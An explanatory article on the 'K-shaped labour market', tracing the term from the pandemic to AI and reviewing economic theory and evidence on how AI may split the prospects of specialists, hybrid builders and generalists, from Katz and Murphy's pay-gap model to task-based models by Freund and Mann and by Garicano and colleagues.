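# The K-shaped labour market: how AI divides the prospects of specialists, hybrid builders and generalists

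## What is meant by a K-shaped labour market

In a K-shaped labour market, jobs or pay rise for one group of workers and fall for another, so the two lines on a chart diverge like the arms of the letter K. Commentators now often use the phrase to describe the effects of artificial intelligence, which they say raises demand for some workers and lowers it for others, even among people with similar degrees in the same industry. In technical work, they usually place specialists, and people who combine several skills with AI, on the upper arm and generalists on the lower one.

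### From the pandemic to AI

Economists use letters as shorthand for the path of a recession: V for a sharp fall and quick rebound, U for a slower return, and L for a fall followed by long stagnation. In 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, people argued about which letter would fit. According to Authers (2025) in *How the K-Shaped Recovery Went Pear-Shaped*, an anonymous Twitter personality called Ivan the K introduced the K. Peter Atwater, an economist who teaches at William & Mary in Virginia, made it popular. Good Morning America's *As COVID-19 financial crisis wages on* credited him at the time with coining it, but Rugaber (2025), in *The K-shaped economy means inflation hurts at the bottom*, reports that Atwater had seen it on social media.

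Atwater had noticed that people who could work from home soon felt much more confident, while hospital workers, supermarket clerks and factory workers felt less confident, according to William & Mary's *W&M professor brings K-shaped clarity back to market discussion* (2025). In 2021 he told Kiplinger, for *Our "K-Shaped," Uneven Economic Recovery*, that the same split existed inside firms, where bosses were thriving while people at lower levels struggled. Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the US Department of Labor, had already told Good Morning America that the two arms of the K were not equal, because only a small share of the economy was booming.

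By 2025 the "K-shaped recovery" had become the "K-shaped economy", a term for the divide between rich and poor households. AI contributed to this divide through the stock market, because spending on data centres lifted the shares of a few large technology companies and the richest tenth of Americans own roughly 87% of the market, according to Rugaber. *The Wage Divide is Widening Again and AI May Be to Blame* (2025), by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, then found a similar split in hiring. Adverts for jobs paying over $100,000 had grown by about 150% in two years, while adverts for jobs paying $30,000 or less had fallen by more than half since January 2023. Among low-paid jobs, wages also grew more slowly in occupations that had adopted more AI, but this is a correlation and does not cover engineers or product managers.

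The version about technical jobs, which supplies much of this subject's vocabulary, dates from March 2026. In the video *I Analyzed Hundreds of AI Job Postings*, Nate B. Jones described the AI labour market as "two markets moving in opposite directions". He said that openings were flat or falling for generalist product managers (who decide what a software team should build), standard software engineers and conventional business analysts. He saw a severe shortage of candidates for roles that "design, build, operate, and manage AI systems", with 3.2 jobs for every qualified candidate, a figure he credits to the staffing firm ManpowerGroup. In his newsletter, in *Your AI credentials don't matter. Your artifacts do*, he uses the split to explain how "infinite jobs" and "I can't get hired" can both be true. Jones had read hundreds of job adverts, from which he identified seven skills, and had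 talked to employers. He was also launching a hiring board and a course for the people he was describing, so he had a reason to present the divide as sharp.

### Four divisions under one name

Jones divides the labour market partly by occupation and partly by whether people can work on AI systems. Other writers divide it differently, and "K-shaped labour market" refers to at least four divisions.

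| Division | Upper arm | Lower arm | Usual stand-in in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniority | Experienced workers | Junior workers | Age or job title |
| Occupation | Occupations that AI helps or barely touches | Occupations whose main tasks AI can do | Occupation codes with an AI score attached |
| AI skill | Workers who can build or run AI systems | Workers who cannot | Words in job adverts |
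| Mix of skills within one job | Specialists and hybrid builders | Generalists | Skills estimated from adverts, résumés or task lists |

The best-known payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), divides workers by seniority. It compares age groups and finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations declined in relative terms, while that of experienced workers held steady. The consultancy PwC's "two-track" labour market instead separates "professionalised" jobs from "democratised" ones, as Tilo (2026) reports in *'Two track labour market' emerges from AI adoption, report finds*. Angel (2026) makes no claim about AI and uses "K-shaped" in *The Stochastically K-Shaped Job Market* to mean only that some people find work easily and others find it nearly impossible, like a new graduate he met who had sent 1,000 applications without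 getting an interview.

The same person can be on the upper arm of the K by one measure and the lower arm by another. A 23-year-old who builds tests for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) is on the lower arm by seniority and the upper arm by AI skill. An engineer who has spent twenty years assembling routine web forms may be in the opposite position. Evidence that junior workers' prospects are worsening therefore does not show that generalists' prospects are, though people often confuse the two when they discuss the K-shaped labour market.

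### Specialists, hybrid builders and generalists

A specialist is a worker whose value rests on deep skill in one narrow set of tasks, such as an engineer who spends her days making slow database queries fast and whom colleagues call when nobody else can find the fault. A hybrid builder combines one solid skill with neighbouring ones and uses AI to take a product from idea to working result. For example, a server programmer might interview customers, have a coding agent write the screens, check the code himself and put the product into use. A generalist has moderate skill across many tasks and no deep skill in any one. On a software team, a generalist might write simple scripts, keep the task list in order, test a few pages and draft the release notes.

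Unlike a generalist, a hybrid builder has one solid skill, but many writers ignore the difference. *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, praises "great engineers" who now also work as product managers, designers and sometimes marketers. By the definition above, they are hybrid builders. A companion letter, *AI rewards generalists who can build new skills*, also puts "generalists" on the rising arm, whereas Jones's generalist product managers are on the falling one.

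The economists also disagree, only partly because they use terms differently. Ma (2026) compares two of them in *As AI creates more entrepreneurs and a skills mismatch*. The market analyst Ed Yardeni thinks companies "aggressively replace generalists with specialized talent". Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate at MIT, would hire the "general-purpose nerd", who masters the latest AI over a weekend, interviews people face to face, makes sense of an old undigitised book and writes the minister a one-page memo. Johnson's nerd is closer to a hybrid builder than to Yardeni's generalist. But the two do differ about specialists. Yardeni sees them as the people in short supply, while Johnson warns anyone betting on a speciality to think about where AI will enter it.

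No official statistic classifies workers as specialists, hybrid builders or generalists. Government surveys can show that two people are both software developers, aged 40, with degrees, but not that one has deep skill and the other broad. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that researchers mostly study occupations and industries, rather than skills or tasks, because those are the data they have. So every study uses an imperfect stand-in. Grouping workers by age puts a highly skilled 24-year-old specialist among the juniors. Occupation codes put all three kinds of developer in one group. Job adverts record what an employer asked for, which may differ from whom it hired, and Jones complains that some employers advertise AI roles mainly to learn from applicants what the employer needs. Estimates of skill depend on the text or task list the researcher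 used.

### Exposure, automation and augmentation

Most studies of AI's effect on the labour market first score occupations for exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. The standard measure comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They used human judgement and GPT-4 to decide whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. A task usually counts as 1 if a general-purpose AI system is enough, ½ if the speed-up would need additional software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if AI does not reach the threshold. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 19% of US workers could see at least half of their tasks affected.

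If workers in an occupation spend 50% of their time on tasks that score 1, 30% on tasks that score ½ because they need additional software, and 20% on tasks that score 0, the occupation's exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × ½ + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. The ½ is a convention. The same occupation would score 0.50 if tasks that need additional software counted for nothing, and 0.80 if they counted in full. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) re-estimated the measure for 18,796 pairs of occupation and task and found that the choice of weight determines whether their index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 benchmark. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right. Economists were still using the 2023 scores in employment studies in 2026.

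Exposure measures AI's potential to affect a job, not job losses or actual use of AI. The 2023 scores give general paediatricians an exposure of 48%, which does not mean that half of them will lose their jobs. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match to Anthropic's records of Claude use have a usage score above zero. People may still use Claude for a task with a score of zero, because Anthropic gives a zero to any task with fewer than 100 observations and to any that the 2023 benchmark rated below ½. They may also use another product for it.

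An exposure score also does not distinguish between automation, where AI does a task in a person's place, and augmentation, where it helps a person do the task. Software testing would get the same score whether a coding agent writes all the tests and the company stops hiring testers, or a tester uses the agent to cover ten times as many cases. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the changes in employment concentrated in occupations where AI automates work. But whole jobs are hard to classify as one or the other. The Burning Glass Institute analysed millions of job adverts and concluded in *Beyond the Binary* that automation and augmentation happen in the same roles at the same time.

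### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a country has 1,000 junior software developers, whose work is highly exposed to AI, and 1,000 junior nurses, whose work is not. Three years after chatbots arrive, it has 950 developers and 1,050 nurses. The 5% fall in developers is little evidence of AI's effect on its own, since a recession could have caused it. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one, which here gives −5% − 5% = −10 percentage points. If the number of developers would have grown as the number of nurses did without AI, there would now be 1,050 developers, and the shortfall of 100 is the estimated effect of AI.

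The result depends on that "if". If interest rates rise in the same years and hurt software companies more than hospitals, the calculation will count the damage as an effect of AI. Larger studies make the comparison across many groups at once. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) follows 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and controls for permanent differences between occupations and for shocks that affected all of them in a given year. A shock that falls mainly on the exposed occupations can still distort the estimate.

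The method's second limit matters more for the K shape because the result doesn't show whether either group shrank. If the invented figures were 1,020 developers and 1,120 nurses, the result would still be −10 points (+2% minus +12%), but both groups would have grown and the chart would have no falling arm. The 16% decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report for young workers is relative in the same way, so readers also need the headcounts to know whether the lower arm falls.

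### Three tests for the claim

Calling a labour market K-shaped requires evidence that one group is rising while another is falling on the same measure. Jones's "flat or falling" covers two different cases, and only the second meets this requirement. Comparing one group's job adverts with another group's employment can also mislead because, as Haldar points out, adverts show the roles companies want to fill, while payrolls show the people who have jobs, and the two can diverge for long periods. Even on adverts alone, it is disputed whether the lower group is falling. In the same month as Jones's video, Lenny's Newsletter, a publication for product managers, reported that openings for them were at their highest in over three years and saw no sign that AI had slowed demand for software engineers.

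For a labour market to be K-shaped in this sense, AI must also be a cause of the divergence, which is hard to show because of its timing. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford institute SIEPR, lists pandemic over-hiring and remote work as other possible causes, and Brookings adds tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. Any of these could have affected occupations exposed to AI more than others.

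Finally, the division has to last. The pandemic's K faded at first. In 2023 and 2024 the inflation-adjusted wages of the lowest-paid quarter of US workers grew by 3.9% a year, against 3.1% for the top quarter, and talk of the K died down. In 2025 the order reversed, with growth of 1.5% at the bottom and 2.4% at the top, according to Minneapolis Fed figures that Rugaber cites. A shortage of people who can run AI systems could fade too. Jones says the skills he lists can be learned. If he is right, the shortage should ease as people learn them, unless the skills employers want change faster than people can pick them up.

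## Theory: how earlier technologies changed the demand for skill

In the 1970s, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described the pay of educated workers as the outcome of a race between technology, which raises the demand for education, and schools, which raise the supply. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, expressed this race as an equation and fitted it to 25 years of American wage data. Much later work on technology and inequality builds on that equation or tries to correct it.

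### The pay gap as a race

The economy in this model has two kinds of worker, skilled and unskilled, which in practice means college graduates and high-school graduates. Firms compete for both and pay each kind what an extra hour of its work adds to output. The pay gap is then:

ln(wH/wL) = ((σ−1)/σ)·ln(AH/AL) − (1/σ)·ln(H/L)

Here wH and wL are the wages of skilled and unskilled workers, and H and L are the amounts of work they supply. AH and AL measure how productive technology makes each group, and ln is the natural logarithm. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily firms can replace one kind of worker with the other. If skilled workers become 1% cheaper relative to unskilled ones, firms raise their ratio of skilled to unskilled workers by σ per cent.

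Suppose that σ is 1.4 and that graduates earn 60% more than other workers. If ln(H/L) rises by 0.20, which is a rise of about 22% in the number of graduates per non-graduate, the log pay gap falls by 0.20/1.4 = 0.143, and the graduates' advantage shrinks from 60% to about 39%. To offset this fall, technology would have to raise ln(AH/AL) by 0.50, a 65% rise in graduates' relative productivity, because (0.4/1.4) × 0.50 is also 0.143.

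Skill-biased technological change is technology that raises demand for more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. A rise in AH/AL has this effect when σ is above 1 and the opposite effect when σ is below 1. With σ = 0.5, the same 0.50 rise in ln(AH/AL) lowers the log pay gap by 0.50. For example, if every surgeon in a clinic needs a nurse to prepare her patients, and a new instrument lets surgeons operate twice as fast while nurses work at the old pace, the clinic will have too many surgeons and too few nurses, so nurses' pay will rise relative to surgeons'. At σ = 1 the technology term is zero, and only supply affects the pay gap.

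An AI tool that helps weaker workers most will narrow the pay gap if firms can easily substitute those workers for stronger ones, and widen it if they can't. An experiment that measures only who becomes more productive therefore can't show whose pay will rise.

To estimate σ, Katz and Murphy used a US household survey covering about 1.4 million workers and sorted them into 320 groups by sex, schooling and experience. They converted all workers into equivalents of college or high-school graduates. A worker with some college counted as 0.29 of a college graduate and 0.69 of a high-school graduate, because pay in that group had moved like a mixture of the two. AH/AL cannot be observed, so they assumed that demand for graduates had grown along a straight line. They found that a 1% rise in the relative supply of graduates lowered their relative pay by about 0.71%, while other forces raised it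 by 3.3% a year. The 0.71 is 1/σ, so σ is about 1.41.

On these estimates, the pay gap widens when the relative supply of graduates grows by less than about 4.7% a year (0.033/0.709). Supply grew unusually fast in the 1970s, and the ratio of graduate to high-school pay among workers in their first five years of work fell from 1.61 in 1969 to 1.44 in 1979. Supply growth then slowed, and the ratio rose to 1.82 by 1987.

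The equation fits the data less closely than that story suggests. It accounts for about half of the variation in the pay gap and does badly around 1980. It also rests on 25 yearly observations, each much like the one before, and Katz and Murphy called themselves "somewhat skeptical" of the estimate. More seriously, it represents technology as a straight-line trend, which could stand for computers or anything else that changed steadily. If the whole 3.3% a year came from graduates' rising productivity, AH/AL must have grown by about 11% a year, or roughly fifteenfold between 1963 and 1987, which is hard to believe. Katz and Murphy had some separate evidence for technology. Most of the shift in demand towards graduates took place within detailed industries and occupations, so changes in what the economy produced could not explain it, and the effect of foreign trade was small.

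### What the model could not produce

In a K-shaped labour market, pay rises for some workers and falls for others. In the two-group model with σ above 1, however, better technology for skilled workers raises the pay of both groups, because unskilled workers become more productive when they have more skilled work to combine with theirs. Skilled workers gain more, so the gap widens. The growing supply of graduates should also have raised unskilled workers' pay.

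In Katz and Murphy's own figures, the inflation-adjusted weekly pay of male high-school graduates in their first five years of work fell by about 18% between 1979 and 1987, while that of young male college graduates rose by about 11%. By the strict definition, this was a K-shaped split, decades before the term was applied to AI. In *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, Acemoglu and Autor (2010) list the model's inability to explain such falls as one of its main faults.

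The model also has only two groups of workers, so it can explain a wider or narrower gap between them but not job polarisation, in which employment grows at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrinks, as a share of the total, in between. This happened in America from the 1980s onwards. Acemoglu and Autor report that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 57% of US employment in 1979 to 46% in 2009. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to trade unions, points out that economists who had developed the two-group explanation later said that it failed for the 1990s and 2000s, when the gap between middle and low earners stopped widening and the graduates' advantage grew more slowly.

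### Routine tasks

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) starts from what computers do rather than from who went to college. It calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Driving through city traffic is ordinary work for an adult, but it counted as non-routine because nobody in 2003 could write down the rules for it. The paper divides tasks into four kinds, according to whether they are routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive.

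| Kind of task | Example | What computers did | Usual place on the pay scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine manual | Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line | Replaced workers | Middle |
| Routine cognitive | A bookkeeper's calculations | Replaced workers | Middle |
| Non-routine cognitive | Legal research, managing people | Made workers more productive | Top |
| Non-routine manual | Driving a taxi, cleaning an office | Little either way | Bottom |

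Autor and colleagues put the first three kinds into a small model. Output is Q = (LR + C)^(1−β) · LN^β, where LR is routine labour, LN is non-routine labour, C is computer capital, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work. Adding C to LR means a computer can do a routine worker's task outright, so no firm will pay the worker more than the computer costs. As computers get cheaper, routine pay falls with their price. Non-routine workers gain because each now has more routine work to draw on. A lawyer, for example, benefits when a search that took a week takes a minute.

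If β = ½ and a computer does one unit of routine work for 0.50, a unit of routine work and a unit of non-routine work both earn 0.50. If the computer's price halves to 0.25, routine pay falls to 0.25 and non-routine pay doubles to 1.00. In this model, cheaper computers alone are enough to produce a falling line for routine pay. Some routine workers switch to non-routine tasks, so the number of people doing routine work shrinks along with its pay. The changes are this large because the model treats a computer as a perfect replacement for a routine worker. With an imperfect replacement, the two lines would diverge less.

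To test the idea, Autor and colleagues matched US government descriptions of each occupation's tasks with census and survey records from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, routine work declined while analytical and interpersonal work grew. The change was concentrated in the industries that were computerising fastest. In the 1960s, before most of them had computers, it was small and statistically insignificant. The change also appeared among workers at every level of education, so it was not a by-product of more people going to college. They calculate that the shift in tasks can explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, such as in the work secretaries did, which counting the workers in each occupation would miss.

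The comparison between industries is better evidence than Katz and Murphy's straight-line trend because it uses data on computers. It is still not an experiment, and Autor and colleagues say the ideal test would need two identical economies, only one of which got cheap computers.

Acemoglu and Autor extended the approach to workers with low, medium and high skill, who divide up tasks ranging from simple to complex. Each group does the tasks in which it has the greatest relative advantage. When machines take over tasks in the middle of the range, medium-skilled workers lose pay relative to both other groups, and some move to neighbouring tasks. If many move to simpler tasks, they compete with low-skilled workers and hold down pay at the bottom. In this model, employment in the middle shrinks, and a group's pay can fall in absolute terms.

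When middle-paid jobs decline, a chart of job growth by occupation, ranked from worst to best paid, is U-shaped. Cleaning and care work gained jobs in the polarising decades, even though the people doing it had acquired no scarce skill and many of them earned little. In the K that commentators describe for AI, by contrast, the lower end does not grow. A study that splits the workforce into a better-paid and a worse-paid half could miss a U, because its lower half would combine disappearing clerical jobs with growing service jobs.

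### The objection about timing

David Card and John DiNardo challenged the technological explanation for rising wage inequality in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (2002). US wage inequality rose sharply in the early 1980s, when few people had a computer on their desk, and levelled off in the 1990s, when computers and the internet spread to most offices. If computers were driving inequality, it should have risen faster in the 1990s. They added that skill-biased change could not explain how the pay gaps changed between men and women, between black and white workers, or between older and younger graduates.

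Economists who took this view proposed another cause, the federal minimum wage. It stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose, and low pay fell behind. A one-off loss like this would raise inequality once and then leave it level, much as the figures seemed to show.

Autor, Katz and Kearney replied in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2008), using survey data from 1963 to 2005. They measured the gap between high and middle earners separately from the gap between middle and low earners. The lower gap jumped in the early 1980s and then stopped growing, as Card and DiNardo's account requires. But the upper gap widened steadily from 1980 onwards, and the minimum wage can explain little of that because it has little effect on people who earn more than the median. Overall inequality seemed to settle only because the two gaps were moving differently.

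That answers the minimum-wage explanation better than it answers the complaint about timing. Autor, Katz and Kearney found that the two-group model still required growth in demand for graduates to slow in the early 1990s, which puzzled them because computers were spreading at the time. They suggested that the task approach could explain this, since a technology that removes middle-paid work can lower middle wages relative to top wages without widening the gap between the middle and the bottom. Economists turned to that approach partly because the older one had failed, so its fit with the 1990s wage figures is weak evidence for it. The task data are stronger support because they come from a different source, and they show the move away from routine work speeding up in each decade after the 1960s. Card and DiNardo's objection therefore weakens the claim that computers simply raise the value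 of education much more than the claim that they replaced particular kinds of work.

### Automation's share of the change

*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) estimates how much the replacement of workers by machines changed relative pay. It divides American workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as age, sex and education, and estimates how much of each group's work machines had taken over since 1980. The share was highest for groups that had done routine work in industries that automated quickly. Falls in the relative pay of these groups account for 50% to 70% of the change in the US wage structure over four decades.

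In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation affects pay in two ways. It raises productivity, which lifts every group's pay, and it removes tasks from some groups, which lowers theirs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that productivity raises everyone's pay by 5% and lost tasks reduce assembly workers' pay by 12%. Nurses, who lose no tasks, end up 5% better off and assembly workers about 7% worse off. If the common gain were 15%, both groups' pay would rise, but the gap between them would be the same. The size of the common gain therefore determines whether a wage gap becomes K-shaped, with one group's pay rising and the other's falling. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that this gain was modest. Replacing a worker with a slightly cheaper machine eliminates the job but adds very little output.

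Their measure of automation is indirect. It relies partly on how far labour's share of each industry's income fell, and that share can also fall because unions weaken or firms gain market power. The link between lost tasks and lower pay remained after they controlled for both.

The 50–70% figure also applies only to pay differences between groups. Katz and Murphy found that sex, schooling and experience account for only about a third of the differences in pay among American workers, and that inequality within groups and the gap between graduates and others changed at different times. The division between specialists and generalists lies mostly within such groups, so studies of group averages would not show whether their pay had diverged.

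### Why AI may not repeat the pattern

The routine-task account depended on a limit of computing in 2003, when a programmer had to be able to state the rules for a task. People often can't state the rules for things they do well, and Autor and colleagues gave the example of reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque. They saw very few programs that could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments, and mentioned neural networks in a footnote as a technology still under development. Today's AI systems learn from examples, so nobody needs to write the rules down, and they can do all of these things.

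Much of the work at the top of the pay scale is now within reach of machines. *Expertise*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Autor and Thompson, 2026), reproduces a chart from a study by the economist Michael Webb in which exposure to AI is highest among workers with degrees and in well-paid occupations. AI can now do programming and analysis, which computers made more valuable in the 1980s and 1990s.

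In the task model, the gains don't necessarily go to graduates. Pay for routine tasks fell towards the price of a computer because a computer could do them, and an analyst's pay for tasks that AI can do will fall towards the price of AI for the same reason. The gains go to whoever does the tasks that AI can't. Those tasks may be in another occupation or in another part of the analyst's own job. Newer models explore this possibility by treating each job as a bundle of tasks.

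Exposure to automation has already proved a poor guide to job losses. In a widely cited study, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford forecast that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, and gave accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation at least a 97% chance. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), employment in those four fields instead grew by 19% in the seven years after the study appeared, and it doubled between 1990 and 2024. Software did take over the calculations in bookkeeping, a textbook case of routine cognitive work, but firms found other work for the people. Forecasts of this kind start from a fixed list of occupations, but the National Academies cite an estimate that more than 60% of current US employment is in job specialities that did not exist before 1940.

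AI may also divide workers by seniority instead of schooling. Seniority-biased technological change lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones. The pay-gap equation fits this case if H and L stand for experienced and new workers. Katz and Murphy similarly compared men who had 26 to 35 years of experience with men who had one to five. The baby boom made young workers plentiful, which could explain much of the long-run growth in the pay gap between these groups, but not its growth in the 1980s, when young workers became scarcer.

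Between 1979 and 1987, wages fell 18% for young male high-school graduates and about 3% for experienced ones. Among male college graduates, wages rose 11% for the young and 2% for the experienced. Young men with degrees therefore did best of the four groups. If AI is seniority-biased, being young is now a disadvantage for graduates, as the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests for occupations exposed to AI.

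An older theory offers another explanation for why young workers might suffer first. Katz and Murphy adopted the labour economist Richard Freeman's idea that any change in demand hits new entrants hardest, because established workers are protected by seniority rules and by their knowledge of the firm. On this view, the fall in factory hiring hurt young men without degrees more than older ones, without any technology that favoured older workers. A drop in demand for programmers of every age would look similar for a few years, because companies would stop hiring before they dismissed anyone. To distinguish such a drop from the effect of a technology that favours experience, researchers would need to know whether companies still want to hire experienced programmers or are only keeping the ones they have.

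## Theory: who gains when AI takes over part of a job

Most jobs combine tasks that AI can do with tasks that it can't. A software developer writes code, but she also finds out what customers want, decides how the parts of a system fit together and explains delays to her manager. If AI takes over the coding, her pay will depend on how good she is at the other tasks, and two developers who earn the same today could end up with very different pay.

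Freund and Mann (2026) model this process in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*. In their model, a job consists of several tasks that must all be done by one person, and people differ in how good they are at each.

### Four workers and two tasks

In a simple example of the model, a job consists of two equally important tasks, coding and dealing with customers. A worker's output is the geometric mean of her two skills, which is the square root of their product. When AI takes over the coding, every worker gets the same machine-written code and spends all her time on customers, so her output equals her skill with customers.

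| Worker | Skill at coding | Skill with customers | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding specialist | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Customer specialist | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Generalist | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Newcomer | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The coding specialist, the customer specialist and the generalist were equally productive before AI took over one of the tasks. Afterwards, the specialist whose task remained became more productive and now produces four times as much as the other specialist, whose productivity fell. The generalist's productivity did not change.

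The newcomer is as good with customers as the customer specialist but can hardly code. In the old job she would have produced half as much as the others, so she probably worked somewhere else. Once AI does the coding, her lack of coding skill no longer keeps her out. A hybrid builder can resemble her, such as a designer who knows what users need and now has a coding agent to build it. But a hybrid builder whose one solid skill is routine coding is closer to the coding specialist.

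The example leaves out prices. If AI makes the product plentiful and its price halves, the four workers' output is worth 0.5, 2, 1 and 2. The customer specialist then only breaks even and the generalist loses half her income. The price would fall less if customers bought much more of the product as it got cheaper. The example also ignores job changes. The coding specialist would leave if another employer still needed people to code, and many newcomers arriving at once would compete with the customer specialist.

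### How Freund and Mann measure skills

The full model has the same structure with more tasks. A worker's pay in an occupation is:

ln(wage) = μ + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃ + …

Each a is the share of working time the occupation devotes to a task, and each s is the logarithm of the worker's skill at it. The term μ (mu) is the same for everyone in the occupation and includes the price of what the occupation produces. A random term accounts for good and bad years.

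When AI takes over a task, the worker divides the freed time among the other tasks in proportion to the time she already gives them. If four tasks take 20%, 40%, 10% and 30% of her time and AI takes over the one that takes 20%, the others grow to 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%. Her pay then changes by:

change in ln(wage) = change in μ + a₁ × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the lost task)

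For the customer specialist, the second term is ½ × (ln 4 − ln 1) = 0.69, which means a doubling. For the coding specialist it is −0.69, a halving. Exposure, a₁, multiplies gains and losses alike, so it measures how much a worker has at stake, while her mix of skills determines whether she gains or loses.

Nobody records how good each American is at each task, so Freund and Mann inferred it. They grouped about 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, into 38 kinds of task. They used a language model to estimate how people in each occupation divide their time among these tasks, and checked the estimates against O*NET's own ratings of importance and a German survey of workers. They then took the pay and occupations of 6,033 Americans between 1979 and 2018 from a long-running survey, and searched for the distribution of skills that best explained this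 data.

The October 2025 version, Freund and Mann (2025), explains the logic with economists and software engineers. Suppose that software engineers only write code and that economists divide their time equally between code and prose. Someone who earned 4 as a software engineer and 2 as an economist must have a coding skill of 4 and a writing skill of 1, since the square root of 4 × 1 is 2. Someone who has only worked as an economist is probably not a brilliant coder, because a brilliant coder would probably have gone into software.

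The estimated model reproduces the size of occupations well, with a correlation of 0.94 between predicted and actual employment shares. It also reproduces the rise in pay for social skills since 2000, which other economists had found separately. It is less accurate on average pay by occupation, where the correlation is 0.49. Differences between occupations account for 13% of the variation in pay in the model, against 30% in the data. Its results on differences between people in the same occupation therefore deserve more trust than its ranking of occupations.

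### Who wins and who loses

Freund and Mann project the effects of AI by assuming that it takes over a share of every kind of task. The share, taken from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, is highest for information processing. In this projection, workers on average gain in moderately exposed occupations and lose in highly exposed ones.

The reason is that people tend to choose jobs that suit them. For example, a worker might have a skill of 4 at her main task, which fills 60% of her time, and a skill of 1 at two side tasks that fill 30% and 10%. Her output is 4 to the power 0.6, or about 2.3. If AI takes over the smallest task, she spends two thirds of her time on her main task and her output rises by 10%, to 2.5. If AI takes over the main task, her output falls to 1.

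The largest gains and the largest losses both go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations, so averages hide most of what happens. The winners are people who entered the occupation for a part of the work that AI doesn't take over, such as administrators who are better with people than with records. The losers stay because they have no better option. Someone who is good at analysing records would look for another job that involves records, but AI is taking over part of that job too. Freund and Mann describe these workers as "trapped". People who move into highly exposed occupations from elsewhere tend to gain, like the newcomer in the example.

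Freund and Mann also find that AI raises pay for social skills and skilled manual work, and lowers it for analytical skills. High earners tend to have more analytical skill, so low earners gain more on average, but only by a few per cent. Many highly educated technical specialists lose in this model, whereas the popular version of the K usually puts them on the upper arm.

Some of these results are new to the 2026 version. In the October 2025 version, average pay rose in the most exposed occupations. *How much of your job will AI take over?* (McKay 2026), a Minneapolis Fed article from January 2026, presents that finding. Pay rose largely because people who were good at processing records left, taking pay cuts, and people who were good with customers replaced them. The October version held the prices of occupations' output fixed, and its main scenario had AI take over record processing completely.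 In the 2026 version, prices respond and AI takes over part of many tasks at once, which makes it harder to escape by changing jobs. These changes probably explain why workers who lose out now stay in their occupations.

The projection depends on several assumptions. Nobody in the model learns a new skill, although that is the usual advice to people whose work is changing. The 2023 ratings predate today's agents, so a current set would probably put more occupations in the range where exposure hurts. The survey also follows a single generation of workers. Finally, Freund and Mann treat each occupation's bundle of tasks as fixed, so a firm can't respond to AI by splitting a job in two or merging two jobs into one. This last assumption matters most for the next set of theories.

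### When a job splits and when it holds together

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job as two tasks. AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone while the person does the other. A bundle is weak if separating the tasks costs little and strong if it costs a lot. In a weak bundle, AI takes over one task and the human job shrinks. In a strong bundle, AI makes the worker more productive, and she still sells the whole service and keeps more of the revenue.

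Even in a weak bundle, employment does not have to fall at once. Suppose a software feature takes 10 hours of human work and a firm sells 1,000 features a year, which comes to 10,000 hours. AI then halves the human work per feature, and the price drops. If customers now want 2,500 features, the firm needs 12,500 hours of human work, but if they want only 1,200, it needs 6,000. Garicano and colleagues find that AI starts to replace workers in weak bundles once demand no longer responds much to lower prices.

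Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, explains why a bundle of tasks can be hard to split in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. One reason is that demand is unpredictable. A customer may call about a small bug that turns out to be a serious account problem, and the company can't know in advance which calls to give to a machine. A manager at a Chinese customer-service firm that had used its own AI model for two years said that separating the tasks would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes". Doing one task can also make a person better at another, as when a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan more accurately. And if AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it is hard to tell who caused a mistake, so banks and regulators want one person to answer for the whole.

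Travel agents had a weak bundle because customers could search for flights and buy tickets online without them. Employment in the trade is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who remained moved to planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. The US government projects that through 2034 jobs for accountants and auditors will grow 5%, while jobs for the clerks who record transactions will fall 6%. Garicano attributes the difference to the accountant's legal responsibility and knowledge of the client.

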